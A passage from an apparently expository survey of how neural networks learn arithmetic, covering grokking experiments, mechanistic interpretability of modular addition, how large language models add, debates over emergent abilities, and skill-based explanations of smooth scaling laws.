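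If this is right, preventing the rounding errors should bring grokking back. Doing the calculation in 64-bit numbers did let networks improve for longer. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on tasks where they had previously been stuck, and the norm of their weights rose substantially as they did.

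That result rules out the strong version of the weight-norm account, in which the norm has to fall, but it does not refute the delay formula for ordinary training with weight decay. In Truong and colleagues' frozen runs, the weights also turned only about 12 degrees from the direction they had when memorizing, compared with about 47 degrees in runs that generalized. Shrinking the weights may be just one way to let them turn. Prieto and colleagues found another when they removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, and their networks generalized quickly, without a long period of memorization first.

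### A matter of chance

Most of these studies rely on typical runs or small groups of runs, which is risky because grokking varies so much from run to run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to retrain hundreds of times, and reported how often it succeeded, defined as reaching 70% accuracy on unseen questions.

The share of possible questions used for training mattered most. For (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, with four digits as input, there are 10,000 possible questions. None of ten runs succeeded when trained on about 8% of them, but all five runs trained on 40% did. The number of possible answers also mattered. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded modulo 8 but only four modulo 10. Since the same network learned the task when trained on more of the questions, its failure at 8% doesn't show that it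 was too small.

Weight decay helped only up to a point. The success rate on (a + b) modulo 10 was 20% without it, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1, and zero at 1.

Ootani next changed how many processor threads shared the work. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how the last digits are rounded. Going from one thread to four reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds, and one seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero. Yet the total number of successes hardly changed, from 74 on one thread to 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no change in the total. A single run is therefore little evidence of whether a network of this size can learn a task, as was already true of the Neural GPU.

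"Grokking" is a somewhat loose term for what happened in these experiments. Training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy, so the experiments measure whether generalization happened more than how long it took. A 70% accuracy threshold is also low for an exact rule. On the simplest task, 80 of the 100 possible sums were in the training set, which left at most 20 for testing.

Ootani also split the four-digit problem between two copies of the network, one that multiplied and one that added. With 160 examples between them, the pair succeeded in all ten runs. A single network given 160 full problems never succeeded, even when it also learned to write out the intermediate results. Those 160 problems are only 1.6% of the 10,000 possible, whereas the pair's 80 multiplications and 80 additions are each 80% of the 100 possible. Some of the adding networks had memorized their part. In one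 run, the pair was 97% accurate when the adder had seen the numbers before and 10% accurate when it had not.

### Transfer to new facts

If grokking produces a general procedure, the network should be able to apply it to new material. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this with invented facts that the network had to chain together. For example, if Ann's employer is Bob and Bob was born in Paris, then Ann's employer was born in Paris. Their transformer, which reused its layers, learned 40,000 single facts, but 2,000 of these never appeared in a chain during training.

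The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but took around a million to chain the held-back facts reliably. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in chains, the network needed only 300,000 steps and used the same internal mechanism. The extra training had therefore made up for missing examples rather than produced a better kind of reasoning.

They then taught the grokked network 2,000 new facts. It could immediately use a new fact as the first link of a chain, but it failed when the second link was new. In another version, training looked like grokking from the outside, but the network was not finding the middle link, and it transferred worse. Even the successful cases only extend one task to new facts, which requires much less than reusing a circuit on a different task.

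### Traces in language models

Language models train under very different conditions. At Power and colleagues' usual batch size, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the same 4,656 equations, whereas a language model normally sees most of its text about once. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of grokking in large language models.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the loss on them had settled at a low value, and matched each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions often rose well after the loss on the matching texts had stopped falling. These delays came at different times for different groups, so the model did not switch from memorizing to generalizing all at once.

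Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each saved model before testing it, so the delay might not come from pretraining alone. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They then grouped the pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

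For five of the six grammatical patterns that suited the test, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same sentences did not usually produce such a gap. But phrases that appear in web text also probably contain more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorization. The evidence so far supports a short lag between familiar and unfamiliar cases within each skill, which is much less dramatic than a network getting half a table entirely right while failing on the rest.

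### What size contributes

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of different sizes on half of the division table for various prime numbers. The smallest networks could not learn even the training half. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay. Only still larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

Networks with more than enough parameters to memorize half of the division table modulo 113 still learned the rule without memorizing the answers first. Song and Ye trained networks on random answers and estimated that they can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the table has 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, so memorizing it should take roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that learned the table were slightly below that size, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a list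 of answers.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Larger networks do both in fewer passes through the data, but the time to memorize falls faster as size increases. Grokking begins at about the size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Across ten primes, this crossing point predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly, though the actual sizes were about a third smaller than predicted. Their fitted curves also implied that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168, but they found cases at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

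Here a larger network is more likely to memorize first, so the delay before generalization is partly a result of having more parameters than the task needs. But according to the fitted curve, doubling the parameters also cuts the number of passes before generalization by a little over half. Since each pass then takes about twice as much computation, the total stays roughly the same.

At the other extreme, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. While the model was memorizing, attention in every part of the network affected its answers. After it had generalized, they could bypass attention in the middle third of the layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but bypassing attention in the early or late layers ruined the model's accuracy.

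On these tasks, a network that at first seems unable to generalize can learn to do so with more training and suitable regularization. But the networks usually trained on a quarter or more of all possible questions, and no training set can cover a noticeable share of all the sums of ten-digit numbers. A network that treats each column separately has a much easier task, because a few hundred sums include nearly every case of the column rule.

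## From 2022: reading the learned algorithm out of the weights

Power and colleagues had seen a circle in the weights of a network trained on modular addition, which showed only how the network stores the numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how such a network uses the circle to add. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to explain a trained network's answers by tracing the calculations inside it.

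Their network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism running side by side. Its feedforward network had 512 neurons, the intermediate values it computes at each position. These sizes imply about 227,000 parameters. They trained the network on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through those sums.

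### Adding by rotation

If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, a sits at the angle 2πa/p. Rotating from there by the angle for b gives the position of a + b modulo p, because a full turn returns to the same point. A network can also use circles on which each step of 1 covers k places instead of one. The number k is the frequency, and the angle for a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/p.

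The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. Attention and the feedforward network then combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

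The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers in the output weights, so this last stage only multiplies and adds. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which is when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. One step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 has cosine −0.2225 and sine −0.9749, while 4 has cosine −0.9010 and sine −0.4339. The identities give

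cosine of the sum = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

sine of the sum = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. The seven scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |

The winner is 2, which is right because 5 + 4 = 9 = 7 + 2.

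With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are only 3.2 degrees apart. The right answer still scores 1, but the numbers on either side of it score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, only about 0.0015 less, so slight noise in the calculation could change the result. Another value of k doesn't help by itself, because 113 is prime and every frequency produces the same set of scores in a different order. With k = 14, for example, the next-highest scores go to the numbers 8 away from the right answer, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one place short of a full turn.

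Combining several frequencies helps because each has different close rivals. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, whose closest rivals are respectively 8, 42, 11, 35 and 50 away from the right answer. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and no other number gets more than about 2.6.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with p. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

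m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here "enough" means that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a fraction δ of the right answer's score. For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above one tenth. Ten frequencies would be enough for a modulus a thousand times larger, whose addition table has almost 13 billion entries. The network would still need a vector for each of the 113,000 numbers, but the addition itself would hardly become more complicated.

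### Evidence for the mechanism

A formula may give the right answers and still poorly describe how the network computes them. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the formula's parts in the weights and then tried removing those parts.

Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the output had almost all their strength in ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

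Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise left over from training. Keeping only the neuron activity outside the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. This is strong evidence, because a description that only resembled the real mechanism would be unlikely to predict both which parts of the network reduce its loss and which parts increase it.

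Nanda and colleagues found the products of sines and cosines among the neurons, but could not fully isolate the calculation that produces them.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network, using two measures. Restricted loss, computed from only the five frequencies in the output scores, measures how well the unfinished algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss, computed with those frequencies removed, measures how well the network can still answer its training examples without the algorithm.

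For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. Excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the five frequencies were contributing nothing. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network gradually came to depend on the trigonometric algorithm for answers it had already memorized. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorized solution.

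The algorithm had therefore formed well before it showed up in the test results. This fits the later theory of Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit and a rule circuit compete inside one network. It may also answer the complaint that new abilities appear without warning as models grow, since a jump in accuracy can follow a long period of steady, measurable change. But the two measures require knowing which five frequencies the network will end up with. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures work only for this task.

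### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks get perfect scores on the same task with a different procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported this second method and named it the Pizza, and named the rotation method the Clock.

The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the vector from one position by a weight that can depend on another position. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with normal attention and one in which every position always got the same weight. Both learned addition modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles, but the one with constant attention did not use the Clock.

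It took the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies on the line from 3 through the center to 9. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on that line too, and so does the midpoint between 8 and 10, which add up to 18, or 6 o'clock. Each sum has its own line through the center. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding which slice of a pizza the point is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for a feedforward network to compute.

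The method breaks down when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the center of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. In the formula for the Pizza's scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, so the network's confidence should depend on the difference between a and b, and Zhong and colleagues found that it does. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With only that circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right. It reached 100% by combining six circles of different frequencies, so that pairs opposite on one circle were closer together on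 another.

The researchers then mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention increased, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched only at a larger share. Width therefore affected which algorithm a network learned, even though accuracy did not differ.

Many of the networks were harder to interpret. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks added. The criterion for a circle was strict, but the networks that researchers understand best are not typical of those that succeed.

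McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer falls within a certain group of numbers, and the groups for different frequencies overlap only at the right answer. A prime modulus has no exact groups, so the network uses approximate ones of numbers close together on the circle for the neuron's frequency. They found such neurons in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

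Both descriptions can be right, just as two programs can sort a list by the same method with different instructions. The disagreement matters when looking for a known algorithm in a new network, because a search for the exact steps of the Clock algorithm would miss a network that uses the Pizza algorithm.

### Multiplication in disguise

The wrong method of analysis can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally, whereas a few frequencies dominate in networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that a few frequencies dominate for multiplication too when the numbers are put in a different order.

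Modulo a prime, the powers of some numbers include every nonzero remainder. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent, so 4 has logarithm 4 and 5 has logarithm 5. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, just as with ordinary logarithms. For 5 times 4, the exponents add up to 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six entries, and 3³ is 6. Direct multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7.

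Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication modulo 113, where the powers of 3 also run through every number except zero. When the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm, the embedding had four strong frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency. No neurons did so when the numbers were in their usual order. The network had apparently learned to place each number on the circle according to its logarithm and then add the logarithms as before, although nothing in the input indicated this order.

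The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of runs with different random seeds for the prime 113. Nguyen did not remove any frequencies to test whether the network needed them, so the evidence is weaker than for addition.

The trigonometric method also turned up in a diffusion model, a very different kind of network that creates images by gradually removing noise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. It grokked, and they found four main frequencies and the same products of sines and cosines inside it. When each number could appear in 256 different handwritten forms, the model did the arithmetic in the early stages of removing noise and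 improved the picture in the later ones.

### From weights to a Python program

Analyzing a single task this way took researchers a lot of work. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks.

Their system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that learns the task and makes no errors on the test examples. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, and groups the internal states it observes into clusters. If the clusters can represent combinations of bits or whole numbers, the network's behavior reduces to a table of which state follows which. MIPS then looks for the shortest formula that reproduces the table and writes it as a Python program.

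On binary addition, the network's internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The extracted program was the schoolbook method applied to binary digits. Michaud and colleagues formally verified that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length. Unlike the controllers of Papazov and colleagues, this network learned from questions and answers alone, though it received the two digits of each column together.

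MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, had three attempts at each task to write a program from example lists. It solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison was only meant to show that the two approaches have different strengths, because GPT-4 Turbo could write many programs far outside the range of these tasks.

Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks failed to learn, so the count is little evidence of how often small networks learn algorithms. It does show that an exact algorithm can be hard to extract even from a small network that has learned its task. MIPS recovered binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. In some failed cases, noise in the internal states caused a few wrong entries in the table. In others, the network stored information in continuous quantities that did not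 form clusters.

The algorithm in a very small network can sometimes be read from a drawing. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, used vectors of two numbers, so every internal state can be plotted as a point on a page. Their transformer has about 250 parameters and learned to respond to a plus sign with the most recent even number. In the plot, the even numbers are spread apart, while the odd ones, which the network never has to tell apart, are bunched together.

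### How large language models add

Neel Nanda, who did most of the reverse engineering of the modular adder, has since written that people often overrate the work. He thinks its main value was proving that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He finds the algorithm itself and the explanation of grokking much less interesting. He also points out that a small model trained on one clean task was an unusually easy case, and that real models are far more complicated.

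The two most detailed studies of addition in large language models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough to be single tokens. To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed.

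A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and feedforward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed recognizable rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

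Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. No single rule gives the answer, but more rules support the right number than any wrong one. To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that implemented one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

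Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an algorithm much closer to the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number as a kind of helix, which combines its position on a line with its positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, attention moved the helices for the two numbers to the final position, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer.

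The circles fit the decimal system. For 37 + 85, the circle of 10 gives a last digit of 2, the circle of 100 gives 22, and the line shows that the answer is near 122 rather than 22. The circle of 10 also makes neighboring numbers easier to tell apart. The number after the right one scores only 0.002 lower on the circle of 100, but 0.19 lower on the circle of 10.

As a test, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with one number changed and then inserted information about the original number. Inserting the model's full internal state for that number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the part described by the helix, which takes nine values, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine values and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore contains most of the information the model uses for addition. On three other tasks,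 including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and one that responds to a particular last digit has a period of 10, so the same neuron can be described as implementing a heuristic or as reading from one of the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found these periods in GPT-J's most important neurons. It is still disputed whether the model first builds a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Their evidence for this is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama 3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use at once.

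The larger models did not learn a cleaner algorithm. The trigonometric network, with 227,000 parameters, gets practically every sum in its table right. GPT-J, about 26,000 times larger, gets 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right, and Pythia-6.9B gets 77.2%. Llama 3.1-8B gets 98.0% but shows less sign of the Clock than GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 relies on heuristics, as the smaller models do. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the first saved version that was good at arithmetic to the last, and saw the heuristics build up gradually, with no sign of an exact algorithm replacing them.

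This comparison doesn't test size alone, because the small network had only one table to learn, while the language models learned arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else. These models all date from 2021 to 2024 and had to answer without writing out any steps. Both studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on separating a number into digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work quite differently.

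## 2022 to 2025: explaining smooth scaling by many separate skills

The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed improved suddenly on unseen sums after a long period with no visible progress. Language models also have to learn arithmetic, among many other things, yet their average loss falls along the smooth curves that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers argued over whether large models really gain abilities in jumps. Some proposed that a very large number of small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

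### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while much larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

Arithmetic was one of their main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Problems with longer numbers required a still larger model. The original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported that the 175-billion-parameter version got about a quarter of four-digit problems right and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

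The Neural GPU had added 2,000-bit numbers with about 31,000 parameters, so addition itself doesn't require 13 billion. Thirteen billion is the size at which one family of models, trained on one collection of text, had incidentally learned some arithmetic. Wei and colleagues warned against treating such thresholds as fixed. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data or because it splits numbers into digits. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the steps of eight-digit addition, the steps began to help at only 40 million parameters.

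### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to scoring that counts only perfect answers. The table compares this scoring with a count of wrong digits, for ten-digit answers from four hypothetical models of increasing size whose digit errors are independent.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
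|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The last step removes fewer wrong digits than either earlier step, but it raises the share of fully correct answers by far the most. Small tests exaggerate the effect because the weakest model gets only about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

To check this on real models, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models. As the models grew, accuracy on whole answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other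 only if the option the model rates most probable in a multiple-choice question is correct. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this on six tasks, where the loss on the right answers improved at model sizes whose accuracy was still close to chance. But scoring doesn't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some emergent abilities were mirages. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Scores began to rise only once a model's training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether they were measured by accuracy or by the Brier score.

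Their arithmetic test could not show what happens between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the sizes of the two largest models they could query. Partial credit is also a problem because it rewards estimating. The LSTM that Zaremba and Sutskever trained got four of six digits right in a product it seemed to be estimating. A steady fall in wrong digits could therefore hide a change from estimating to calculating, which is the change that matters for whether a model has learned an algorithm.

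### Deriving a smooth curve from separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, accept that individual abilities can arrive suddenly and try to explain why the total loss is smooth anyway. They start from three assumptions. Predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a given one or it hasn't. Networks learn the most useful ones first. Finally, the usefulness of the skills follows a power law:

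p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here p(k) is the share of tokens that skill k helps to predict, and α sets how quickly this share falls as k increases. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose also that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

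L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …]

The bracket is the share of tokens that depend on skills the network still lacks. For large n, this sum is close to the area under the curve from n onward, which calculus gives as n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)). So

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above a, which further learning could remove, therefore follows a power law. Doubling the number of skills multiplies this loss by 2^−α.

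With α = 1, for example, a network that has learned ten skills lacks the ones needed for 5.8% of tokens, and after twenty skills this falls to 3.0%, close to the predicted halving. Language models seem to have a much smaller α, about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the remaining loss, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. Even a network with a million skills would lack the ones needed for about 30% of tokens. The millionth skill would help with only one token in 40 million, so even if the network learned it suddenly, the change in average loss would be too small to notice.

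Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size. The loss then falls with size as a power law with exponent α. They also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. Rarer skills take more text to reach that minimum, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1).

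In the original fit of the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for size was 0.339, so this last prediction implies a data exponent of 0.253. The fitted data exponent was 0.285, a little closer to 0.253 than to 0.339. Michaud and colleagues noted this as mild support but called the published exponents too messy to settle anything. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues no longer supports the prediction, because its data exponent (0.366) is larger than its size exponent (0.348), and the model requires it to be smaller.

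### Five hundred small problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on a task designed to satisfy its assumptions. Each input had 500 switches, one of them on, followed by 100 random bits. Each switch was assigned three of those bits, and the network had to answer whether the three bits for the switch that was on contained an odd or even number of 1s. They set α to 0.4, so the most common of the 500 problems came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

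The networks were simple, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, which implies roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. On each problem, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more common problems, and the average loss over all 500 problems fell smoothly. Larger networks solved more problems, as did networks trained on more data. This shows that separate skills can produce a smooth scaling law, at least when the data has the right structure.

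The predicted exponents were less accurate. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training time was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because the networks learned the rare problems faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the exponents on this task also change with the settings of the training method. With the best settings, they tended to fall between the predictions of the quantization model and a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill lets the next one start.

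### Looking for skills in language models

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The value α = 0.083 comes from the six smaller models, since the largest did not fit the curve. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens depend on several skills, but a theory in which learning is gradual can explain it too.

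They then tried to identify individual skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated how each parameter would have to change to improve the prediction further, and grouped tokens that called for similar changes. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

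That agreement is very weak evidence. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, so doubling the number of skills could remove anywhere from 3% to 26% of the remaining loss. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the 500 parity problems, where the true slope was −1.4. The method also puts every token in exactly one group, so it would find separate groups even if there were no separate skills.

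Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss. The midpoint of the curve marks when the model learned that token. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, in a pattern close to a power law. Using these learning times and one typical shape for the drop, the researchers could reproduce how fast the total loss fell. In the examples they compared across three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the drops were noise.

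This is good evidence that much of the smoothness comes from averaging over tokens that models learn at different times. It is weaker evidence that the models are learning separate skills. An S-shaped curve has only one main drop, so fitting one to a token's loss gives that token a single learning time even if the model improved on it in several stages. Two tokens learned at the same time may also have nothing else in common.

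A power law can also arise without separate skills if networks approximate one complicated smooth function, with larger networks doing so at a finer resolution. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines the two ideas in a theory where some datasets mainly require this kind of approximation and others consist of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

### Progress during a plateau

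If a network learns a single algorithm suddenly, something must be happening inside it beforehand. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for this in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, several problems about graphs (points joined by lines), and finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The models had roughly 3,000 to 50 million parameters, and their training took between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or up to 10¹⁶ for multiplication. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about 20 million times as many operations as 10¹⁵.

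The researchers trained 18,544 models and kept the best result for each amount of computation. On six of the ten tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range and then dropped steeply. The scoring method cannot explain these drops, because the loss gives partial credit for every token. Model size doesn't fully explain them either, since they also appeared when only the amount of data increased. Unlike in grokking, no model saw the same example twice, so the models did not have to memorize a training set first.

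Naidu and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned any intermediate steps during the plateau. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read intermediate quantities, such as the carry in an addition, from a model's internal vectors. The probes often succeeded well before the loss began to fall steeply. The researchers call such quantities quiet features.

Binary addition shows why a useful step in learning may not lower the loss. Each bit of the answer is 1 if the two bits in its column and the incoming carry include an odd number of 1s. A model that knows the carry and one of the two bits, but not the other, can only guess the answer bit. The loss falls once the model can combine all three.

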